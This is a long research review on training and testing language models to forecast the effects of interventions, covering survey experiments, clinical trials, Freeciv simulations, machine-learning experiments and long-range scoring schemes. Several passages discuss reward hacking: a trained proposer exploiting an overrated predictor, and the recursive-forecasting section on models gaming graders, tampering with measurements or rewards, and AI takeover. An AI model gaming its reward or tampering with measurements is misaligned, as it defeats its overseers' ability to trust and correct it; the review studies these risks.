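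Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments*, measured both kinds of error on the same simulated answers. The data came from an experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate-related interventions or to a control group. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how much work people did to have up to eight trees planted. Three small language models predicted each participant's answers from the participant's profile and, for treated participants, the intervention text.

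The language models were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale when predicting individual answers, and two ordinary regression models were off by 23 to 24. When predicting average effects, the language models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4.

Li and Ji then chose prompts by how well they reproduced answers in the control group, as a developer without experimental results would do. The best prompt by this standard showed the model six real answers from similar people. It made individual answers more realistic for all three models but made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on tree planting rose from 8 points to 44. A prompt that had the model reason from values to beliefs to behaviour reduced the effect error in eight of the nine combinations, but it didn't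 consistently make individual answers more realistic, so a developer looking only at realism would have had no clear reason to choose it.

Across countries, the two kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each intervention had about 80 participants per country and the measured effects were therefore imprecise. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 25 × √(2/80), or about 4 points, and even a perfect forecast would miss the measured effect by about 3 points on average. Noise of this size would hide part of any real relationship, but it can't explain an increase from 8 points to 44.

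The models made their largest errors when predicting what people did. Belief in climate change had a correlation of just 0.11 with tree planting among the human participants, compared with 0.39 in the simulated answers and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. When Li and Ji reversed the message of an intervention, predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but predicted effects on tree planting followed no consistent pattern. The models seem to have predicted behaviour partly from attitudes. For the bus question, a model could make the same error by predicting that someone will stop driving because they like the idea of free buses.

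These results cover only climate psychology and three small models, two of them already old by 2026 and none trained on experiments. A model trained on SocSci210 might do better. The regressions also had an advantage because they were fitted to real answers. Still, the study gives developers a good reason to choose models and prompts by their errors on measured effects whenever such measurements are available, as Li and Ji also recommend.

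### Hiding the drug from the model

A model can also predict effects fairly well with little information about the treatment. Suppose a mid-sized city will try a policy to reduce traffic, with road counters recording the result after a year. From that description, a model might predict a fall of 2% because most such policies achieve about that much. If it would predict the same fall for free buses, higher parking charges and a poster campaign, its forecast is useless for choosing between them.

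Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested for this with data from ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry where researchers describe their clinical trials and later post results. Software paired each treatment group with a control group in the same trial and calculated the difference in the main outcome, which gave 9,996 effects from 7,207 trials. Koyun audited 100 pairs from an early version and found that 24 were invalid, some because they compared two doses of the same drug. After repairs, 96 of 100 were valid. SocSci210's automatic check wouldn't have caught mistakes like these.

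The main test used 878 effects on yes-or-no outcomes from 655 trials whose results appeared in 2023 or later. Language models read each trial's plan and predicted the effect, then predicted it again with the drug's name and all descriptions of the treatment hidden. The disease, the patients, the outcome measure and the type of control stayed visible. Koyun also trained a conventional statistical model on 3,136 effects from earlier trials, once with the treatment information and once without. A skill of 0 means predicting no better than always guessing the average effect from those earlier trials, and 1 means perfect prediction. Chance variation in the trials limits the achievable skill to about 0.91.

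| Forecaster | Treatment hidden | Treatment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.462 | 0.570 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.356 | 0.404 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.293 | 0.351 |
| Model trained on the registry | 0.297 | 0.211 |

Claude Sonnet 5 kept about four-fifths of its skill when it was not told which drug was involved. Telling it the drug removed 20% of the remaining squared error (confidence interval 8% to 31%). For the two smaller language models, the reduction was about 8%, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

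The rest of the plan often reveals the drug, so the four-fifths of the skill that remains after censoring may still partly depend on it. For example, a trial in ulcerative colitis patients who have never taken a biologic drug is probably testing an advanced therapy. From the censored plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the class of drug correctly 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The drop from 0.570 to 0.462 therefore measures only what the specific treatment adds to what the plan already implies, and the treatment's full contribution is probably larger. Claude Sonnet 5 also responded sensibly to changes in a version of the test with slightly more information. When Koyun swapped the treatment and control groups, the model's forecast changed sign in 86% of cases, and naming an unrelated drug gave worse forecasts than naming none.

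After training on 3,136 measured effects, the registry-trained model had learned what trial results usually look like, but information about the drug made its forecasts worse, even for drugs in its training data. It relied on simple word statistics, so a language model trained on the same effects might learn more, but Koyun didn't try that. Koyun suspects that Claude Sonnet 5 learned about drugs from pharmacology and published findings in its original training text. If so, a few thousand trial results could help a model make better use of what it has already learned about treatments, but they can't replace that knowledge.

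Developers could run the same test on any forecaster of policy effects by hiding the policy, asking again, and measuring how much worse the forecasts become.

### Published and remembered results

Published experiments are a biased sample because researchers are less likely to publish null results. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 TESS experiments and found that those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, mostly because researchers hadn't written up the null results.

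Selective publication also inflates published effects. If studies have a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations and a standard error of 0.077, as in a typical SocSci210 experiment, about a quarter of them will find a statistically significant benefit, and their average estimate will be about 0.20. A model trained only on significant results would in this case learn to predict about twice the true effect. This inflation might partly explain why GPT-4 and human forecasters overestimate effects, though nobody has shown this.

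SocSci210 largely avoids the problem because TESS archives data whether or not a journal accepts the paper. However, the agent failed to convert 111 of the 321 studies. Some lacked usable descriptions or suitable questions, and many of the rest were too hard for the agent to parse, so complicated experiments are probably under-represented. ClinicalTrials.gov has results for only a minority of the trials that should have reported them, and Koyun notes that the type of sponsor is the best predictor of whether results appear.

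The model's training data may also include the results. The Nature study found that GPT-4's correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended, which is good evidence that memorisation isn't the main reason for them. Chen, Hu and Lu checked papers from 2024 separately, but economists often circulate drafts years before a journal publishes them. In Koyun's test, Claude Sonnet 5's training data extended beyond every trial with a yes-or-no outcome, so memorisation could have improved its predictions. For Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data end in December 2023, Koyun isolated 217 effects with no results available before then. Showing the model the treatment reduced the error by only 1% on these effects, against 10% on the others, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether that difference is real.

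Memorised results are a bigger obstacle for training than for a single test. As with old news, a model that has memorised a trial's result can earn its reward by recalling it. Trials take years to finish, so new results to replace the memorised ones arrive slowly. The 217 effects that were not in Llama's training data came from only 152 trials, and a more recent cut-off would leave fewer.

### From survey experiments to bus fares

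Even perfect labels from survey experiments would answer questions very different from the bus question. SocSci210 contains closed questions put to Americans, usually about something they have just read. A council wants to know what people will do over a year, and Li and Ji found that errors were largest in predictions of behaviour.

A trial with real bus passes comes closer, but it measures what happens when a few people get a pass and the city stays the same. The standard calculation assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. If everyone travels free, the buses may become crowded, the council may cut routes to save money, and emptier roads may tempt other people to drive. None of this would show up in a trial with 1,000 pass holders among several hundred thousand residents.

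To include these effects, researchers would have to randomise whole cities. Suppose 80 councils agree to take part and half of them, chosen at random, abolish fares. If yearly changes in traffic have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across cities, the standard error is 5 × √(2/40), or about 1.1 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 3 points. After a year, the developer would have one label, for the average effect among cities willing to have their fare policy assigned at random.

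Smaller trials can still supply parts of the answer. In the earlier calculation, the fall in traffic depended on what share of the new bus trips replaced car trips, which the council didn't know. A pass trial that recorded every journey would measure that share directly, at least for the volunteers and the existing bus service. A model trained on many such results might learn to estimate the share for new cities, but it would need another source for estimates of crowding and route cuts.

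## Simulated games and machine-learning experiments that can be rerun

In a simulated world, a developer can save the state, copy the file, change one thing in the copy and run both versions, hundreds of times each if needed. Holland's "scientific solution" to the missing outcome assumes that two units are alike. Two copies of a file meet that assumption, which is doubtful for cities or pupils. It is much less certain that training a model on simulated worlds would improve its predictions about interventions in the real one.

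### A strategy game stopped at turn 60

ForecastBench-Sim is set in Freeciv, a free strategy game in which several countries build cities, research technologies, trade and fight. Lee and colleagues stop each game at turn 60 and describe its state in a report of about 300 lines, plus maps. The report gives each country's government, money, technologies and cities, shows how these have changed, and lists the main events. In one game, the Komi have 19 cities and 261 gold, and the Uyghurs have recently discovered the Republic, a new form of government.

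The forecaster sees only this report. A typical question is whether the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The game then continues to turn 270, and a program reads the outcomes and calculates the scores. Eleven worlds yield 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities.

For an intervention question, the researchers copy the saved game at turn 60, edit the copy and let the game continue. One edit they tried switches a country's government to a Republic. Another adds 500 gold to a country's treasury, which would nearly triple what the Komi have.

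The game is hard to predict even without edits. The nine models studied most closely had an average Brier score of 0.205 for turn 90 and 0.264 for turn 270, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. They made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so their forecasting errors didn't come from misreading the report.

### What "intervention gain" measures

Lee and colleagues calculate the intervention gain by having a model forecast the same event twice, once from the report alone and once after being told about the edit. They score both forecasts against what happened in the edited world. The gain is the first Brier score minus the second. If the event happens in that world and the model's forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the gain is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

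All nine models had positive average gains, between 0.029 and 0.057 for the Republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold. Learning about the edit therefore helped them forecast the edited world. This doesn't show that they knew what the edit would change, because the calculation doesn't use the unedited world. If the event in the example would also have happened without the edit, the true effect would be zero. The model's forecasts would still imply an effect of 0.2, and the gain would still be 0.20.

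A model might also change its forecast just because a question contains an "if". As a placebo control, the team gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165 with that condition and 0.169 without it. With the real switch to a Republic, the score rose to 0.360. The team concludes that the wording alone doesn't explain the model's reaction.

That conclusion is reasonable, but 0.360 is a poor score, worse than always answering 0.5. Lee and colleagues don't state in the text which world's outcomes they used to calculate each of the three scores. If the 0.360 is based on the edited world, Opus 4.5 was badly wrong about what a Republic does, but if it is based on the unedited world, even a model that understood the edit perfectly could have scored worse. Opus 4.5 wasn't one of the nine models with positive gains, so the results don't contradict each other. Lee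 and colleagues call their intervention tests demonstrations, and the tests are too small to show anything beyond the fact that the method works.

### Right direction, wrong size

A larger Freeciv test compares the two branches directly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, built 475 worlds and saved each at four points. From eligible points they ran the game without an edit, ran it again as a check, ran it with one of eleven real edits, and ran it with a trivial edit as a placebo. The difference between a model's forecasts with and without the edit is its predicted effect. The main score, called capture, is

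1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the actual effects).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0.

In the main setting, all eleven language models scored below 0, with Claude Opus 5 the best at −0.08. Ten of them predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but they were so wrong about the size that assuming no effect would have been more accurate. They changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real edits. When a model got the direction right, it predicted more than twice the actual effect in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model.

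Models that forecast well without an intervention didn't always predict an intervention's effects well. GLM-5.3 was the best at predicting quantities when nothing was edited, but seven other models were better at predicting the direction of an effect.

Rerunning a game doesn't remove chance. Loading or editing a saved game can change which random numbers the program uses next, so a battle may turn out differently for reasons unrelated to the edit. Li and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster who knew the game's complete state and all its rules could reach a capture score of only 0.39.

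### What training on the game would take

Both groups used their games only to test models. Lee and colleagues propose extending ForecastBench-Sim by replaying each world many times with different random numbers and using the frequency of the event as the answer. A developer could start with this extension to train models on it.

Suppose an event happens in 60 of 100 replays with the edit and in 45 of 100 without it. The label for the effect is then 0.15, with a standard error of

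√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.07.

Replaying each branch 1,000 times reduces the standard error to about 0.02. No trial in real cities can produce a label like this one, which describes one particular world.

Eleven worlds would be far too few, because hundreds of questions about the same world depend on the same wars and discoveries. The developer would also need many kinds of edit, or the model could memorise what a Republic usually does. She would have to reward the predicted difference between the branches, because if she scored each branch separately, the model could earn most of the reward by getting the general level right, as with the survey experiments.

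The game could also supply many rare events. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which models estimated a value that a country's future treasury had a 10% chance of ending up below. By the last turns, about half of the treasuries were below that value. Real economies collapse too rarely to correct such overconfidence quickly, but a developer can generate as many collapsing game economies as she needs.

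### Training on puzzles with exact answers

*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on counterfactuals, using small invented problems. In one, four children at a party receive between 1 and 12 sweets each. Anna is happy with at least 4 and Bill with at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10.

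Suppose Anna gets 5 sweets, Bill gets 7 and Dave gets 2, and Dave is happy. If Anna weren't happy, Dave wouldn't be either, because his 2 sweets aren't enough on their own. A program can compute both whether Dave is happy and whether he would be if Anna weren't. The second result is a true counterfactual label for a single case, which the journalist in the bus example could never get.

The team trained Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, in three ways.

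- **Supervised:** a larger model writes an answer that begins with the correct "yes" or "no", and the small model learns to imitate it.
- **Preferences:** the small model answers each question several times, and training makes its correct answers more likely than its wrong ones.
- **Consistency:** the model answers the factual and the counterfactual question in one conversation. Its reward depends on whether the two answers together show correctly if the cause was necessary or sufficient for the effect.

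In the party puzzle, training on only one kind of question reduced errors on that kind, but the model's judgements about sufficiency improved only when it was trained on both kinds.

The team then used three more realistic problems, about choosing breast cancer treatments, finding faults in power lines, and school mathematics. The table shows average error rates after training, where 1.00 is the untrained model's error rate. A → B means the effect of A on B.

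| Trained on | Tested on | Supervised | Preferences | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | A → B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| A → B and B → C | A → C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| A → C and A → B | B → C | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| A → C and B → C | A → B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A → C | B → C | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| A → B | A → C | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.04 |

Training carried over well when the model had to combine two links it had practised separately. For example, a model that had learned how fares affect passenger numbers, and how passenger numbers affect traffic, might be able to predict how fares affect traffic. But when the cause stayed the same and the effect was new, training made the model worse, and consistency feedback doubled its errors. Practice on how fares affect passenger numbers could therefore harm its forecasts of how fares affect the council's budget.

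These tests each stayed within one problem, so they don't show whether practice on power lines helps with medicine. All causes and effects are also yes-or-no. Most importantly, the model can read the rules in the question, whereas a council doesn't know the rules that connect fares to traffic. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses computer code for similar training. It cites studies in which reinforcement learning carried over to new tasks better than supervised training, which tended to produce memorisation.

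### Predicting which research idea will win

Machine-learning experiments are real interventions on systems whose rules nobody wrote down. A researcher can train a model with and without a change, compare the results, and repeat both runs to check them. Nobody can reliably predict the results.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected labels for machine-learning experiments from published papers. Each training question describes two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of making a chatbot break its rules. The label is the idea that won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cut-off. Student annotators corrected the test labels, but not the training labels, over several rounds, and the share of mistakes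 they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

GPT-4.1, given a tool for searching earlier papers, got 52% right before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help, probably because its reasoning was poor to begin with. The older GPT-3.5 improved only from 45% to 54%, which suggests that the labels work best with a model that already has knowledge of the field.

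The untrained model's score of 52% is well above chance. The model saw each pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory answers counted as wrong, so random guessing would score only 25%. If the untrained model contradicted itself on 30% of the pairs, it was right on about 74% of the rest. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to give consistent answers.

On 45 difficult pairs, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours on each of these unpublished ideas, so new labels take a lot of researchers' time even in this field.

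Papers seldom report that the authors' own method lost, so a model could score well by recognising which idea the paper was promoting. Wen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas made little difference. They also tested 289 features suggested by a language model, such as how specialised an idea was. Accuracy averaged 81% when the feature favoured the winner and 69% when it didn't, and they acknowledge that the model may still rely on misleading clues.

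*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used results from public leaderboards as labels for a similar task. Its small fine-tuned models matched or beat much larger models that had not been fine-tuned, though only on language-processing research.

### What 2,653 experiments can teach

Published results leave out most failures. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, ran their own experiments and kept the failures. They collected 2,653 records from nine environments, each with a fixed starting recipe for building or running a language model. Each record describes a change to the recipe and how much it improved the result. The experiments took about 172,000 hours in total on H100 chips.

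Claude Opus 5 read these records along with each question, rather than being trained on them, and predicted the gain from a change it hadn't seen. Two simple statistical methods used the same records. Nearest neighbours predicts the median gain of the most similar past changes, and ridge regression fits a weighted sum of a change's features. The table shows how well each method ranked the changes, as an average correlation over five environments, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

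| Source of the records | Claude without records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression | Claude with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same environment | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Other environments | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

With records from the same environment, both simple methods did better on average than Claude without records. With records from other environments, they did much worse, while Claude still improved. For example, variants of Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters, had mostly helped elsewhere, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted that a variant would improve the result by 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Even without records, Claude predicted that the result would get worse by 0.035.

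The evidence for transfer is modest. Records from other environments raised Claude's average correlation by 0.10, and in two of the five environments the improvement could be due to chance. All five environments also train small text models in broadly similar ways, so the results show transfer only between similar settings. The labels are also somewhat noisy. Repeating an unchanged recipe with different random numbers typically moved the result by 0.003 to 0.006 bits per byte, so a single run can't reliably detect smaller gains.

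The predictions could still save money, since a typical experiment cost about $127 and predicting the results of 16 proposed changes cost about $6. When Claude picked three of the 16 changes to try, records from other environments roughly halved the average gap between the best of its three picks and the best of all 16.

### Predicted results as rewards

A second paper from the same Amazon group, *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses such predictions as training rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to training recipes. They estimate that actually testing 25,600 proposals could cost over $16 million, so they had GPT-6 Sol read a set of real results and predict the gain from each proposal, and they based the reward on that prediction.

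Training a model on a predictor's ratings creates the same risk as training on human approval, because the model may find proposals that the predictor overrates. When the predictor kept the same 100 records, its accuracy at telling which of two proposals was better fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing. It overrated one harmful change to a model called NanoChat, and that change's share of the NanoChat proposals rose from 30% to 79%.

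To fix this, the team paused training three times, ran proposals that the predictor rated highly, and added the real results to its records. The share of NanoChat proposals containing the harmful change then fell to 8%. The whole procedure used 200 real experiments. On standard text models in tasks kept out of training, the trained model's proposals improved results by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.007 for GPT-6 Sol's own proposals. The untrained Qwen's proposals made results worse by 0.008. The trained model also did well on a family of language models that it had not seen in training.

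On the same text models, training Qwen to copy 300 recorded proposals made its proposals worse, and training it to copy only the successful ones made them worse still. The periodic checks were useful but not essential, since giving the predictor 100 extra random records at the start, without later checks, led to an average improvement of 0.015.

A developer working on transport policy couldn't correct her predictor this way. If it overestimated the benefits of free buses, she would have to try them in real cities to find out.

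### Would the skill carry over to a real city?

The case for training on rerunnable worlds is strongest for errors that models also make elsewhere. Models overestimated the effects of edits in Freeciv, just as GPT-4 overestimated effects in survey experiments. Training on thousands of measured effects might teach a model to predict smaller effects in both settings. Similar transfer occurred with OpenForecaster, where training on news questions also improved calibration on science questions.

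How readily a model should predict large effects depends on the world it is making predictions about. If most edits in the game do very little, a model trained there may learn to predict small effects everywhere, including for policies that work.

Correlations between game scores and real forecasting scores provide limited support. Across 30 models, ForecastBench-Sim scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on real ForecastBench questions. But they also correlated at 0.48 with an index of general capability, which correlated at 0.68 with ForecastBench. If general capability were the only link, we would expect a correlation of about 0.33 (0.48 × 0.68), and with 30 models the difference between 0.33 and 0.43 could easily be chance. Li and colleagues report higher correlations, between 0.79 and 0.95, but each is based on only four to six models. Even a strong correlation would show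 only that the same models do well on both tests, which doesn't establish that training on one improves performance on the other.

The main objection is that society is much more complicated than these worlds. Lee and colleagues note that Freeciv's rules are fixed and its players follow scripts, so skill in the game may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. The labels also reflect quirks in the game's code. In the standard game, several personality traits of the computer players had little or no effect, and Li and colleagues had to change the program to make them matter. A model trained on the standard version would have learned that a ruler's personality matters little, even though the labels were accurate for that game.

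Much of the skill also seems to be knowledge of the game itself, which would not help a council. GPT-5.6 Sol's capture score rose from −0.60 to 0.13 when it had tools and a manual of the game's rules and typical patterns.

A simulated city with buses would resemble the council's situation more closely, but its builder would have to decide what share of new bus trips replace car trips, which is the figure the council doesn't know. Running the simulation a thousand times would measure the effect of any chosen share precisely, but wouldn't show which share is right. Machine-learning experiments avoid this problem because nobody chooses their results, but they involve no passengers, drivers or councillors who might react to a change.

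To test transfer directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on the measured effects of edits in a game and another on plain forecasts from the same game. Both copies would then predict the results of randomised human experiments completed after the models' knowledge cut-off. If the first copy did better, it would have learned something about interventions that applies outside the game. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

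## Scoring long-range forecasts against later or other forecasts

Suppose the council also asks whether the city will have half as many cars in 2046 as it has today. A developer training a model now can't wait for the 2046 count, so she can only compare the forecast with other forecasts, such as the model's own later ones, those of skilled people, or the model's answers to related questions.

### A chain of monthly forecasts

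*Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, describes a hypothetical model called Requiem. Its developers could wait about a month for outcomes, so Requiem learned to forecast well up to a month ahead. A reward model graded its longer-range forecasts immediately. Asked in August about a November election, Requiem gives a polished answer that is worse than its short-range record would suggest. It may be capable of a good forecast, but training only taught it to make long-range answers look good to the grader, which can also happen when the graders are human.

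Arun's remedy is to replace the three-month forecast with three one-month forecasts. In August, the model predicts the answer it will give in September. In September, it predicts its October answer, and in October it forecasts the election itself. The table shows an invented example in which the candidate wins.

| Date | Forecast | Label, one month later | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0.55 | 0.75 (September's forecast) | 0.0400 |
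| 7 September | 0.75 | 0.70 (October's forecast) | 0.0025 |
| 7 October | 0.70 | 1 (the candidate wins) | 0.0900 |

Predicting a future forecast should lead to the same answer as predicting the election. Suppose in August the model predicts that the September polls will move its forecast to either 0.75 or 0.35, with equal probability. Its best prediction is the average, 0.55, which is also its current probability that the candidate will win. It might score better by predicting a mistake that it will make in September. But Arun argues that the September model could also predict that mistake and would lose reward by making it, so the best strategy at every step is to predict the true result.

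The September forecast is also a less noisy label than the election result. Its variance in this example is 0.04, compared with 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25 for the result. However, like a market price, it passes on its errors to the model trained on it. Ye and colleagues avoided this by scoring every forecast against the outcome, but then no labels are available until the outcome is known.

Arun's chain closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods that train each estimate towards the next one. The update rule is

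V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) is the September forecast. The reward r is 0 because nobody has voted yet, and γ is 1 because later rewards count fully. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If α is 0.1, the August forecast moves from 0.55 to 0.55 + 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.55) = 0.57. In November, the result, 1, replaces the next forecast, and October's forecast moves from 0.70 to 0.70 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.73. The result affects the earlier forecasts only indirectly, when the model is trained on similar questions and its September forecasts move towards improved October ones.

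The main difference is that Arun wants to change the model's incentives more than its skills. The developers tell the model how they will score it. Arun hopes that a model that already forecasts well but cares only about near-term rewards will then give its best answer, even before any training.

### Why the chain needs a real outcome

A model that gives the same forecast in August, September and October predicts its own later forecasts perfectly, whether it answers 0.9 or 0.1. Only the election result distinguishes the two answers, with squared errors of 0.01 and 0.81 respectively for the October forecasts. Without that result, the model could earn full reward by repeating any number, which is why Arun calls the final outcome essential.

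The developer would get labels every month for the question about 2046, but none would contain information from 2046 until that year. A chain about the effect of free buses would have no last step.

Errors can also accumulate along the chain. Arun considers a model biased towards high probabilities. Suppose its answer p maximises −(p − m)² + cp, where m is the expected value of its next forecast and c is the strength of the bias. The maximum is at p = m + c/2. With c = 0.04, October's forecast is 0.02 too high, September's 0.04 and August's 0.06. A monthly chain to 2046 has about 240 steps, so the first forecast would be close to 1 whatever the evidence. Arun notes that the bias grows exponentially under the logarithmic score.

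Training works against this bias, because each forecast is on average 0.02 higher than the one it predicts. However, that gap is small compared with the changes that news ordinarily causes in forecasts. If forecasts typically move by 0.2 in a month, the gap takes about 400 questions to reach twice its standard error.

Even a real outcome can be a poor label if the forecast influences it. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The model forecasts that they won't, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, which makes the forecast come true. This problem affects every method that rewards forecasts for coming true.

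The measurement can also be unreliable. A model whose reward depends on the city's road counters has to predict their readings, even if drivers have started to avoid the streets that have them. Arun is more worried about AI systems that tamper with the measurements or take control of the rewards. A model asked whether AI systems will take over might then give whatever answer those systems would later reward. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that resolve well before any takeover. Arun also warns that if these forecasts are used as rewards for a second model, that model could learn to tamper with the measurements on which they depend.

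The model must also believe that its developers will do the later scoring. Arun reports no experiments, so it isn't known how well the method works or how serious these problems are.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Other people's forecasts are available immediately. In reciprocal scoring, an organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes this method for questions that nobody can resolve, including questions about the distant future and the effects of policies. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly has an incentive to give her best estimate of the truth.

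A forecaster might also expect the others to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Any of these agreements wins the prize, and nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, they have to work hard too. This solution assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same number.

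To test the method, the researchers recruited 1,284 people online in June 2021 and randomly divided them into three groups. They asked everyone to predict ten numbers for 30 June, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. In one group, $100 prizes went to the people who came closest to the outcomes, and in another, to those who came closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the winners were drawn at random. The table gives median errors on a scale where 0 is the control group's average and lower is better. The "full range" column also covers people's estimates of how high or low each number might be.

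| Prize for | Best estimates | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to outcomes (superforecasters only) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best estimates, the two kinds of prize worked about equally well. For the full range, reciprocal scoring produced about two-thirds as much improvement as rewarding accuracy, and this difference is probably not due to chance (p = 0.03). The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

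The experiment is good evidence that people make an effort to predict a skilled panel. It is weaker evidence about long-range questions, because the superforecasters who set the target were competing to be accurate about outcomes less than four weeks away. A panel answering a question about 2046 would have no outcome to motivate accuracy or reveal its mistakes.

### Agreement about COVID-19 policies

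Karger and colleagues then tried the method on a real policy problem. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters each predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first under existing policies and then under 13 new policies or combinations of policies. They were told to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately and changed nothing else at the time. This kept them from treating a mask mandate as a sign that the epidemic had become worse, as they could in an ordinary conditional forecast. Reciprocal scoring is therefore one of the few ways to reward answers to questions about interventions.

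The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a three-week stay-at-home order, a mask mandate and free masks to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020. Later studies support parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit from banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But several of these studies found little evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, although the teams ranked them highest among single policies. Karger and colleagues point out that the orders in those studies were often less strict.

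The forecasts of total deaths show how agreement can hide a shared error. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. If the other team's median was also about 280,000, someone who correctly predicted 379,000 would have lost money because their forecast was almost 100,000 away from that median. In the earlier formula for the error of a crowd, b² + s²/n, reciprocal scoring penalises the individual errors behind s but not the shared error b. Copies of one language model probably share even more errors than human experts do, so training them to predict each other could reinforce those errors.

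The choice of panel can also determine the label. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought specialists and superforecasters together to discuss threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither had changed the other's views much. A developer can't use reciprocal scoring to determine which group's labels are better.

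### How well people forecast decades ahead

A panel's median is a useful label only if skilled people can forecast that far ahead. Old predictions provide limited evidence about this because many are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The forecast has no range or probability, so it's unclear how close the true figure had to be for it to count as correct.

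The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts that avoid this problem. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and generalists for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders. After the last questions resolved in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

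The table shows how well people distinguished cases where a change happened from cases where it didn't, as reported in the researchers' reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023). The score is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a change received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Topic and forecasters | 5 years | 25 years |
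|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

The specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons hardly became less accurate as they looked further ahead. Their average 25-year forecasts for India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all later declared themselves nuclear powers, were between 0.71 and 0.75, while the generalists' were between 0.51 and 0.54. But the specialists also gave Iran 0.52, and they were no more accurate than the generalists on borders, where their average Brier score was 0.097 and the generalists' was 0.092.

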